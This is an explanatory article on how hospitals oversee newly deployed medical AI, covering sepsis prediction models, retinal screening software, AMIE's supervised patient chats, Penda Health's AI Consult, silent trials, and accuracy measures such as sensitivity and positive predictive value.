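# Clinician Backup and Data Scientist Oversight When Medical AI Is First Deployed

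## What do clinician backup and algorithm oversight mean?

Hospitals, clinics and telehealth services use artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate patients' risks, read scans, answer patients' questions and, in a few places, take clinical actions. All these systems make mistakes, and health services rely on two arrangements to find them. Clinician backup means that a licensed clinician can stop, correct or replace the system's decision about a patient. Algorithm oversight means that data scientists measure how the system performs across many patients and act when it performs badly. Here, "data scientist" means anyone trained in statistics or machine learning who does this measuring, whatever their job title.

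### One alert, two jobs

A seventy-year-old man, for example, is on a surgical ward two days after a bowel operation. Overnight his pulse has risen and his blood pressure has fallen. He may have sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Fluids and antibiotics help more the earlier they start, so the hospital runs software that recalculates every patient's risk of sepsis each hour. When the nurse opens his chart at six in the morning, she sees a warning. She has to work out whether the cause is sepsis, pain, a slow bleed or a badly placed blood-pressure cuff.

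*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes COMPOSER, which went live in two emergency departments of the University of California San Diego in December 2022. COMPOSER estimates the risk that sepsis will begin within four hours. When the score exceeds a set threshold, the nurse who opens the chart sees a warning with the main reasons for it and records a response: she suspects no infection, treatment or tests are already under way, or she will tell the doctor at once. Her judgement concerns one patient, and she has evidence that the software lacks, such as how the patient's skin feels and where the patient says it hurts. Nurses and doctors count such bedside cues among their advantages over alert systems, according to *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of professionals'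 views.

A nurse at the bedside cannot judge whether the alerts as a whole deserve her attention. Any useful alarm is sometimes wrong. Thirty false alarms in a month, spread over thirty nurses, might mean that a laboratory feed has broken, but each nurse has seen only one of them. The San Diego team therefore built a dashboard that tracks the median value of every input and compares it with limits drawn from the original training data. Every two weeks, the team also recalculates how many sepsis cases the alerts pick up and how many alerts are right. A plan written in advance sets how far performance can drop before the team must retrain the model. This monitoring does not help the nurse decide what to do for the patient she is treating.

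### The measures

Oversight relies on a handful of measures, and a hypothetical ward of 1,000 patients can illustrate most of them. In this ward, 50 patients develop sepsis. The software flags 40 of them, as well as 95 of the 950 patients who do not develop sepsis.

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags, here 40 of 50, or 80 per cent. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the system does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90 per cent. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. The system flags 135 patients, of whom 40 have sepsis, so the positive predictive value is about 30 per cent. A nurse who answers an alert will therefore find no sepsis about seven times in ten.

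Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is. With prevalence standing for the share of patients who have it,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

On a ward where only 10 patients in 1,000 develop sepsis, the same software, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would flag 8 true cases and 99 false ones. Its positive predictive value would fall to about 7 per cent.

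Staff can trade these measures against each other by changing the score at which the alert fires. Lowering this threshold catches more sick patients but also flags more healthy ones. The choice is partly clinical. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) set the threshold of a kidney-ultrasound model to aim for 90 per cent sensitivity because they judged a missed obstruction especially harmful.

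Calibration is how closely predicted risks match how often events occur. If the software gives each of 100 patients a 20 per cent risk of sepsis, about 20 should develop it. If only 5 do, the predicted risk is four times the actual rate, though the software may still rank sicker patients above healthier ones.

All of these figures can become inaccurate through dataset shift, a difference between the data a system was built on and the data it now receives. *Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Settings* (Fihn, Saria and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. At some hospital, doctors once ordered a blood lactate test only to confirm a suspicion of sepsis. A model trained on those records could treat the order itself as a sign of sepsis, whatever the result. If the hospital later starts ordering the test more widely, false alarms increase even though the software hasn't changed.

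Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should have led the user to reject it. For example, a doctor might start sepsis treatment because of the alert, even though the surgeon's note from an hour earlier already explains that the patient's fast pulse is due to bleeding. The catch rate is the share of the system's harmful errors that the reviewing clinician corrects. If the system makes ten such errors in a month and clinicians correct seven, the catch rate is 70 per cent.

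A data scientist cannot tell from the approval log alone what share of the AI's errors clinicians catch. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, point out that close agreement between a system and its users may reflect appropriate reliance or too much of it. A low number of edits to an AI draft is just as ambiguous, since the draft may have been good or the reader may have been careless. Someone has to review the cases to establish whether the AI and its users were right.

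### Three meanings of backup

People use "backup" for three different arrangements, and a hospital can have one without the others.

In its strictest sense, clinician backup means that a clinician checks every output before anything happens to the patient. Sepsis Watch, which went into use in Duke University Hospital's emergency department in November 2018, worked this way. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how a nurse from the rapid response team reviewed patients on a tablet and telephoned the emergency physician about each one who met the criteria for sepsis or was at high risk of it. A patient moved to the treatment list only after the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible, had independently reviewed the case and confirmed it.

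Backup can also mean taking over when the system defers or fails. COMPOSER labels a case "indeterminate" when the patient's data differ too much from its training cases, and staff then continue without a score. Handing a case to a human in this way is called escalation, and the system, a patient or another professional can start it. Takeover is easier when the system defers, because the deferral marks when a human must step in. If the system is wrong and flags no uncertainty, a human can take over only if somebody notices the error.

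The remaining sense of backup is that care has to continue while the system is off, as it does in a power cut. During its six-month pilot, Sepsis Watch was available 99.34 per cent of the time, which leaves a little over a day of downtime. Sendak and colleagues list one planned maintenance stop, two occasions when the application was unavailable, and one when the data had not updated. That last fault is probably the most dangerous, since old numbers on a screen can look much like current ones. The design gave Duke some protection, because Sepsis Watch was added to ordinary emergency care and the department's own staff still carried out every test and treatment. A clinic that has cut staff or let a skill lapse because the software does the work has less to fall back on, whether the system fails or is shut down deliberately. Poursoltan and colleagues count suspension and permanent withdrawal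 among the normal responses to poor performance.

### Four kinds of system

What a backup clinician can do depends on what the system produces.

A risk score, such as the sepsis alert, gives a number or a warning, and backup consists of staff deciding whether to act on it. Backup works much better against false alarms than against missed cases, because a patient whom the score misses produces no alert, and staff can find him only through ordinary vigilance. Its success also depends heavily on who receives the warning. The San Diego team chose nurses because they open charts often, while an emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients and never open the right chart in time. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, a systematic review, finds that the literature deals inconsistently with who should receive alerts and how many alerts staff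 can manage.

Image-reading software analyses an X-ray, a retinal photograph or a slide of tissue. A radiologist or pathologist can check it unusually directly, by looking at the same picture and forming an independent opinion. How much protection this gives depends on what the software is used for. If it only moves suspicious films to the front of the queue, a radiologist still reads all of them, and the main danger is delay for a film that the software wrongly ranks low. If it clears normal films by itself, nobody looks at the abnormal films it clears by mistake. Some image-reading software is used where no specialist is present. Fihn and colleagues mention a device that screens for diabetic eye disease in primary care and selects patients for referral to an ophthalmologist. A second opinion on the picture must then come from elsewhere, and a patient whom the device passes as healthy may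 not get one.

Two kinds of conversational assistants need different backup. Some draft a reply or a clinical note, which a clinician edits before it goes out. Others talk to patients directly. Poursoltan and colleagues observe that staff may not be able to review every message from these assistants because no member of the clinical team is in each conversation. Staff depend on the system to escalate the right conversations, and they read transcripts afterwards to find those it should have escalated. Errors can be hard to notice in the text. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, warn that fluent text can omit a critical alternative diagnosis or convey more certainty than the evidence justifies.

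The fourth kind acts without case-by-case approval. It might phone patients for routine follow-up or, as in a recent Utah programme, refill prescriptions. A clinician can intervene only after the system has acted or when it hands over a case, so backup depends on staff finding an error while they can still correct it. For example, a pharmacist can hold back a wrong refill only until the patient collects it. For systems that carry out several steps in a row, Baydili and colleagues ask for limits on what the system may do, auditable records, a way to recover from errors and a way to reach a human.

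The boundaries between the four are loose. For example, a chat assistant that gains access to the ordering system becomes a system that acts, and its existing backup may no longer be enough.

### The order of a rollout

A cautious hospital brings a system into use in stages, and the clinician's share of the checking shrinks as evidence accumulates.

| Stage | What happens | What the clinician does | What the data scientist does |
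|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective testing | The system runs on stored records of past patients | Helps to settle what the right answer was | Compares outputs with known outcomes |
| Silent trial | The system runs on live patient data, and those giving care do not see its output | Treats patients as usual | Measures local accuracy, missing data, delays and the number of alerts |
| Pre-issuance review | Each AI decision waits for approval | Approves, changes or rejects it before it takes effect | Tracks rejections, edits and patient outcomes |
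| Retrospective review | Decisions take effect at once | Checks them afterwards and reverses errors where possible | Measures error rates and the time to correction |
| Sampled review | Decisions take effect at once | Checks only a fraction, after the fact | Draws the sample and estimates the error rate among the rest |

Retrospective testing is easily confused with retrospective review. Testing uses old records and puts no one at risk, while review examines decisions already applied to patients.

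A silent trial is also called a "shadow trial" or "silent evaluation". *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS project that began with one. Radiologists could not see the software's findings, so automation bias could not affect their reports. In some silent trials, a few clinicians do see the outputs. Before Sepsis Watch went live, Duke ran it for three months out of sight of frontline staff, while clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases with a 72-hour delay and were instructed to call the treating team if a patient needed immediate help. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that hidden outputs can reveal diagnostic performance and technical faults but cannot directly establish whether the tool saves pathologists time, since nobody is using it.

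Other authors divide the path differently. Kwong and colleagues have three stages: development, silent trial and clinical evaluation. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* has six, of which the fifth is a randomised trial and the sixth is surveillance in routine use. Poursoltan and colleagues object to treating the stages as a progression towards a better endpoint. They argue that more automation is not inherently better, and that for many uses a clinician's review of each output may remain the right arrangement permanently. A sepsis alert, for example, could reasonably stay at pre-issuance review for as long as it is in use.

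According to *Transforming sepsis management*, most AI models go into use after retrospective testing and occasionally a test on outside data, and few undergo prospective evaluation in real care. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, describe silent trials as under-used, and *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found no formal guidelines for running one. When a hospital goes straight from testing on stored records to live alerts, the nurse on the surgical ward receives warnings whose local error rate nobody has measured. The data scientists' work also becomes harder, because once staff act on alerts, prompt treatment may prevent the deterioration that the software predicted, and a correct warning then looks like a false alarm in the records.

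## Why do good test results not settle whether a system is safe at a new hospital?

A good test result shows how a system performed on a particular set of patients, equipment and records, and those at a new hospital are different. For an alert to help anyone, staff have to measure something and record it, the hospital's computers have to pass the record to the model, the model has to turn it into a score, and somebody has to act sensibly when the score crosses the threshold. A system that tested well can fail at any of these steps. An early fault, such as a blood test entered in a field that the model does not read, makes every later step unreliable.

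Developers have often tested at too few sites to find such faults. Lu, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Deploying clinical machine learning*, cite a count of 130 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. For 93 of them, the public record contained no evaluation at more than one site. That count is old, but there is still little evidence on what happens after development. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched four databases up to February 2026 and found only 18 studies or reports that met their criteria, few of which followed a system in live use.

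### The same accuracy, fewer true alerts

A system's positive predictive value can be lower at a new hospital simply because the condition is rarer there, as in the hypothetical ward with fewer sepsis cases. Suppose a system has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent at a hospital where 10 per cent of patients have the condition. A second hospital, where 2 per cent have it, installs the same system.

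| Per 1,000 patients | First hospital (10% have the condition) | Second hospital (2% have it) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 100 | 20 |
| True alerts | 80 | 16 |
| False alerts | 90 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 80 ÷ 170 = 47% | 16 ÷ 114 = 14% |

The number of true alerts falls by four fifths, but the number of false alerts hardly changes because almost no one at either hospital has the condition.

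The calculation is optimistic because it assumes sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the system moves to a new hospital. The history of one widely used sepsis model suggests they often change.

### A label that stood for something else

Epic Systems sells hospitals across the United States electronic record software that includes a model for scoring patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic developed and validated the first version on 405,000 patient encounters. The company reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

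Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked that claim at Michigan Medicine in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They reviewed 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (about 7 per cent). The model's AUROC was 0.63. With the alert threshold at 6 on a scale of 0 to 100, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18 per cent) but missed 1,709 of the stays with sepsis (67 per cent). About 12 per cent of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess eight people to find one case.

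Much of the gap came from what the model had learned to predict. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gives two reasons in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic's developers had identified septic patients from billing codes, which hospitals and departments apply differently. They had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. A model trained on such labels can score well by recognising that a doctor already suspects sepsis, which does not help the doctor. The Michigan team therefore discarded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Later work at the same university, described in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), found that the model could not separate high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment.

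Epic disputed the 2021 findings. In a statement quoted by Jercich, it argued that the researchers had picked a low threshold, which suits a rapid response team that wants to flag many possible cases, and that attending physicians and nurses would need a higher one. It said that hospitals must tune the model before use, and that even at the researchers' setting the model would probably have found 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic also cited a sample of 11,500 patients in which its system was associated with 4 per cent lower mortality from sepsis.

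The objection about the threshold is fair as far as the number of alerts goes, but a higher threshold would have missed even more than 67 per cent of the septic patients. It also would not have changed the AUROC, which takes in every possible threshold. The more important result concerns the 183 patients who had sepsis and did not get antibiotics in time. An alert might have helped them, but the model flagged about 38 stays for each one. The two sides had used different definitions of when sepsis begins and who has it, and Singh did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. A hospital that reads only the AUROC will not notice that the definitions differ.

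Michigan's result was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pools three studies covering more than 900,000 patients or stays and reports an AUROC of 0.65. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, individual validations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. All these results concern the first version of the model, released in 2018, which more than 100 organisations were still using in August 2025, by Epic's own count.

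### Sicker patients and missing blood counts

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, starting as soon as each had switched it on. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and the new version outperformed the old one at every site. All four systems had first adjusted the model to local data, so the study cannot show how it performs without that adjustment.

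Even after the adjustment, the sites differed considerably. To catch 60 per cent of septic patients, the University of Michigan would have to set the threshold at 14 and Emory Healthcare, in Atlanta, at 37. If Michigan used Emory's setting, it would catch far fewer. Positive predictive value also varied, but in the opposite direction to what base rates alone would predict. At Michigan, 4.1 per cent of the patients in the analysis had sepsis, and 13 per cent of those flagged had it. At MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland, only 1.8 per cent had sepsis, yet 20 per cent of those flagged did, because specificity was 96 per cent there and 83 per cent at Michigan.

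Sicker patients are a likely explanation. Michigan's hospital is a referral centre, and many of its patients have abnormal pulses, blood pressures and laboratory results for reasons other than infection. The model's task is easier in a population where most people look well. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that researchers found the same pattern when they studied the first version at several centres. It did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

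The headline figures leave out some patients whose data were incomplete. In a patient's first hour, the second version gives reliable scores only if the result of a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test, has come back. Some patients met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without this result, and Wong and colleagues excluded them on Epic's advice. The excluded patients made up between 10 and 30 per cent of septic patients, depending on the site, with the highest share at Michigan. If we count Michigan's excluded patients as missed, sensitivity there falls from 60 per cent to about 42 per cent. How well the model detects sepsis at a hospital therefore depends partly on how quickly its laboratory returns blood counts, which tests at other hospitals cannot measure.

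### Poor lighting, slow connections and the nurses' own plans

Equipment and working habits had a similar effect on software that read eye photographs in Thailand. The Thai health ministry wanted to screen 60 per cent of people with diabetes each year for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, but the country had only about 200 retinal specialists for some 4.5 million patients. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, which could take up to ten weeks. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that Google's software could deliver a reading in under ten minutes and had been more than 90 per cent accurate in the laboratory.

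For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses in 11 Thai clinics that used the software. Google had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to reject any photograph below a set standard, so that a blurred picture would not produce an unreliable result. Nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Staff told those patients to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or time off work. Some nurses believed the rejected pictures showed healthy eyes, and some spent time retaking or editing them. The clinics also had to upload the photographs to a remote server. At one clinic with a slow connection, a nurse said staff had screened only ten patients in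 the first two hours, although people had been waiting since six in the morning.

An accuracy figure covers only the photographs that a system accepts. If software reads 90 per cent of accepted photographs correctly but rejects a fifth of all photographs, it gives a correct answer for about 72 per cent of all photographs. The share rejected depends heavily on who takes them. In a study covered by MDedge, 42.5 per cent of retinal photographs from primary care, where medical assistants took the pictures, were ungradable, against 14.5 per cent from specialty clinics, which had a trained photographer. Performance also varied tremendously among retinal algorithms that regulators had approved or clinics were already using, according to the investigator Aaron Lee, whose conclusion Charters reports in *AI algorithms a work in progress*.

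The Thai nurses also planned to use the software for more than screening. Some hoped to improve their own reading of retinal photographs by comparing it with the software's results. Others wanted proof to show doctors who dismissed their assessments. "They don't believe us," one told Beede and colleagues. Neither use is unreasonable, but laboratory accuracy tests don't cover them, and a wrong reading does more damage when a nurse is learning from it or using it to settle a disagreement with a doctor. Staff can also come to depend on a system in less visible ways. Lu and colleagues warn that once a tool is part of the routine, a clinician may wait for a result that never arrives because the software has failed without notice.

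The Thai researchers relied on observation and interviews, so their study does not establish how many patients skipped the second appointment or lost sight as a result. It also does not show that the software read eyes badly, since the problems in the clinics were mostly in other parts of the screening process. In a larger Thai trial, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, specialists checked the software's reading of every image, and accuracy for sight-threatening disease was 94.7 per cent.

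### How to run a silent trial

A hospital can find many of these faults in a silent trial, before anyone relies on the system. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent trial of the second version of Epic's model at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine acute care hospitals in the north-eastern United States.

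The team began by matching each input the model expects to the corresponding field in its own records, which is easy to get wrong. At Mass General Brigham, for instance, the model treats a blank entry for oxygen delivery as meaning that the patient is breathing room air. If a ward charted oxygen somewhere else, the model would treat its patients on oxygen as breathing room air. The team then trained the model on about 250,000 local encounters from early 2023.

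From 17 March to 31 August 2024, the model scored every adult patient every 15 minutes. The hospitals stored the scores but did not show them to clinicians. The team kept the model's version and settings fixed throughout, since a change would have left them with results for two different systems. Afterwards, they used the records to work out who had developed sepsis and when. They checked this method by reading 35 randomly chosen charts, a small sample for a study of 198,494 encounters.

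The results depended on the definition of sepsis. The model had been trained on Sepsis-3, which is common in research. The US government uses SEP-1 to judge hospital quality and the Adult Sepsis Event definition to track sepsis across the population.

| Definition of sepsis | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
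| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

Under the Sepsis-3 definition, with a threshold of 9 chosen to balance missed cases against false alarms, the model caught 82 per cent of septic patients. It also flagged 21 per cent of all encounters, and staff would have had to assess almost nine patients to find one with sepsis. No threshold brought the positive predictive value above 50 per cent. A manager can use such figures to plan staffing or to decide that the alerts are not worth the work.

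The trial also showed how much easy cases can raise an overall result. About two thirds of the encounters were emergency department visits by people who then went home, and hardly any of them had sepsis. The AUROC was 0.89 across all encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department. Ward nurses would see the alerts for these admitted patients.

Earlier researchers had found that the first version's AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.47 when they kept only the scores from before treatment. Dutta and colleagues also checked the second version for this problem. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, it remained accurate when they discarded scores that came after an order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but its AUROC fell to 0.75 when they discarded all scores after the first order for a lactate test. Doctors often order lactate because they suspect sepsis,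 so some of the model's accuracy may still come from their suspicion. Discarding those scores may also have changed the mix of patients in the comparison, which makes the drop hard to interpret.

A silent trial tests a system only during the months it runs. The Mass General Brigham team saw no decline over five and a half months, but conditions can change abruptly. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes one such change, a jump in sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic. Some hospitals also cannot run a clean comparison. The four health systems that adopted Epic's second version already depended on sepsis alerts, so Wong and colleagues judged it unfeasible to hide both versions from staff at once.

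### Why the first weeks are still a test

A silent trial in the Thai clinics could have revealed the refused photographs and the slow uploads, but not nurses editing pictures to get them accepted or patients not turning up at a distant clinic, because the output would have been hidden. A silent sepsis trial also cannot show whether nurses answer the alerts, whether doctors treat patients sooner, or how many people get antibiotics they do not need.

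How well a model predicts can be a poor guide to what happens once people use it. Dutta and colleagues describe a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44 per cent after staff began receiving alerts from the first version of Epic's model, which had performed poorly in validation. The alerts may have helped, perhaps by making staff think about sepsis more often. But the study's researchers identified septic patients from billing codes, and a hospital that pays more attention to sepsis will also find milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if no more patients survive. Dutta and colleagues consider the risk of bias high and call for further study of how the newer version affects patients.

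When a hospital first shows staff the system's output, it begins to test how they respond, which no earlier stage could do. At the settings in the Mass General Brigham trial, roughly eight of every nine flagged patients would not have sepsis. After a week of such alerts, a nurse may respond more slowly to the next one, or a busy doctor may start antibiotics for everyone the model flags. The hospital can learn how its staff will react only by watching them treat real patients, and any mistakes in the meantime will affect those patients. This is the basic reason to have a clinician in place from the first day who can overrule the system before its error reaches the patient.

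## What does a clinician do as backup during first use?

A clinician who backs up a new AI system can watch it work, check its results, or do the work herself and have the software check it. These arrangements differ in what she can see and how late she can step in. Researchers have tried them with real patients in Boston, Thailand and Kenya.

### A doctor watching every chat

AMIE, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, is a conversational system from Google that asks patients about their symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested it with 100 adults who had urgent appointments at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Google funded the study and employs many of its authors. Up to five days before the appointment, each patient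 typed answers to AMIE's questions. AMIE then listed conditions the patient might want to discuss at the visit.

A doctor, whom the researchers called the AI supervisor, watched each chat from start to finish. Seven specialists in internal medicine shared the job. The patient joined a video call and shared the screen, so the supervisor could read every line as it appeared. The supervisor's camera and microphone stayed off during the chat, though the patient knew that a doctor was watching. The supervisors had trained on four stop criteria and had to interrupt if they saw any of the following:

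- an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or somebody else
- significant emotional distress related to the conversation with the AI
- potential for clinical harm, in the supervisor's judgement
- a request from the patient to end the session.

Someone without medical training could probably apply most of this list, but the criterion about clinical harm requires a doctor's judgment. It covers errors that nobody wrote down in advance, such as reassuring a patient whose symptoms suggest a heart attack.

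When the chat ended, the supervisor stayed on the call to answer the patient's questions and correct anything AMIE had got wrong. Without that conversation, a patient could have spent five days worrying about a mistaken diagnosis or ignoring a serious one. After the first ten patients, the team stopped recruiting until staff had read all the transcripts and were satisfied that the supervision worked.

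Supervisors did not stop any of the 100 chats, but they spoke to the patient on three occasions. In one case, the supervisor asked about symptoms to check for a possible emergency and found none. In another, the supervisor explained which changes should send the patient to emergency care. In the third, the supervisor corrected AMIE, which had described an operation as upcoming when the patient had already had it. A hospital that counts only stops would miss all three, so it should probably log smaller interventions too.

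A hundred chats are too few to rule out a rare but serious error, and these patients were at fairly low risk. Clinic staff had already judged that none of them needed emergency care, and the researchers excluded people with known pregnancies or mental health complaints. None of the participants went on to need emergency referral, so, as Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge, AMIE's ability to handle such a case safely with real patients remains unstudied. They add that patients who know a doctor is watching may behave differently, for instance by not challenging the system with things they have read online. Halfway through, the team replaced the underlying model with a faster one, so the 100 chats tested two versions of the system.

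Eight weeks after the visit, three doctors read the charts of the 98 patients who had kept their appointments and settled on a final diagnosis for each. AMIE's list included that diagnosis in 88 cases (90 per cent). The diagnosis was among the first three suggestions in 73 cases and at the top in 55. No diagnostic test had confirmed the final diagnosis in 52 of the 98 cases, so those diagnoses relied partly on the doctors' judgement.

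A panel of doctors also compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the clinicians who saw the patients, without being told which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the appropriateness and safety of the plans, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians could examine the patient, open the medical record and read AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only the chat. The comparison therefore doesn't show which reasons better from the same facts.

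Live supervision takes one doctor's full attention for every conversation, so no clinic could sustain it for long. Brodeur and colleagues call it resource intensive and mention a lighter arrangement at Alan Health, where a physician has to rate each reply from a chatbot called Mo within 15 minutes. The physician does not have to sit through the whole conversation, but a patient could act on a bad reply before the rating arrives.

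### A specialist reading the same picture

In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, the larger Thai trial, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues used regional retina specialists as second readers, or over-readers, instead of a live observer. They ran the software at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020 and analysed 7,651 patients with diabetes. The software read each patient's retinal photographs on the spot and recommended whether to refer. An over-reader can change the referral but cannot examine the patient or ask how well they see.

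*Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (Yuan and Lee, 2022) reports that a panel of three American retina specialists determined the correct readings. For sight-threatening disease, the Thai specialists' accuracy was 93.5 per cent, about one percentage point below the software's, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference in sensitivity was larger and statistically significant. Out of every 100 patients with sight-threatening disease, the software missed about 9 and the specialists about 15.

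A backup that misses more disease than the system can still be useful if the two miss different patients. How useful it is depends on which rule the programme follows when they disagree, and the table compares four. The figures for the software alone and the specialist alone come from the trial. The others are calculated assuming that the two make mistakes independently.

| Who gets a referral | Sensitivity | Specificity |
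|---|---|---|
| Everyone the software flags | 91.4% | 95.4% |
| Everyone the specialist flags | 84.8% | 95.5% |
| Everyone whom either flags | 98.7% | 91.1% |
| Only patients whom both flag | 77.5% | 99.8% |

If the specialist's decision is always final, adding her to the process lowers sensitivity from 91 to 85 per cent. A hospital could easily adopt that rule without thinking, because it seems natural for the expert to overrule the machine. It would be safer to let her add referrals freely but require another opinion before she cancels one. However, of every 1,000 patients without sight-threatening disease, the software alone would refer 46, and referring everyone whom either reader flags would raise this to 89. Thailand has few retinal specialists to see them. The gain in sensitivity would also be smaller in practice than in the table, since a dim or unusual photograph is likely to mislead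 both readers.

Routine backup in Thailand may be weaker than it was in the trial. Yuan and Lee point out that the national programme's usual graders are not retina specialists. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared such graders with an algorithm on 25,326 images from the programme. For disease that warrants referral, the graders had a sensitivity of 74 per cent and the algorithm 97 per cent. These results are old and a poor guide to the accuracy of current retinal software, but giving the backup clinician the final decision is still a problem wherever the clinician is less sensitive than the system.

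### Software that checks the clinician

Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, reversed the roles by having AI back up the clinician. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has had three years of training and a year of supervised internship. AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, reads the officer's notes during the visit. Each time the officer completes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the tool returns a colour. Green means no concern, yellow marks advice that the officer may open or ignore, and red marks a possible serious error. The officer must acknowledge a red alert before continuing but can leave the decision unchanged.

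*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the rollout from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda randomly chose half the officers at each of 15 clinics to receive the alerts. For the other half, the software recorded the alerts without showing them. The study covered 39,849 visits and 106 clinicians. Independent physicians, who did not know which officers had the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

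During the main study period, which began in March, officers with AI Consult made 32 per cent fewer errors in taking a patient's history than colleagues without it, 10 per cent fewer in ordering tests, 16 per cent fewer in diagnosis and 13 per cent fewer in treatment. Errors were still common. The published figures imply that the raters found a treatment error in about 57 per cent of visits without the tool and 49 per cent with it. Some of these may have been record-keeping errors, since the raters saw only the notes. When two raters assessed the same visit, they often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis, so independent confirmation would be useful.

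In the first month, officers had training but no coaching, and between 35 and 40 per cent of their visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same as among officers who couldn't see the alerts. Penda's managers reviewed the alerts, found most of them sound and decided to press officers harder to act on them. They appointed respected colleagues at each clinic to explain the tool and its limitations, and discussed real cases in which an officer had acted on an alert. They also told each officer how their share of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues'. The share fell to 20 per cent in the group with the tool and stayed at 40 per cent in the group without it.

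This change coincided with fewer errors. The reduction in treatment errors was 4 per cent in the first month, which could have been chance, and 13 per cent afterwards. The reduction in diagnostic errors rose from 6 to 16 per cent. Coaching probably explains some of the improvement, but Penda had meanwhile made the software faster and adjusted what triggered a red alert. The reduction in testing errors did not grow. Coaching also did not help everyone, since the officers who left the most alerts unresolved got worse towards the end.

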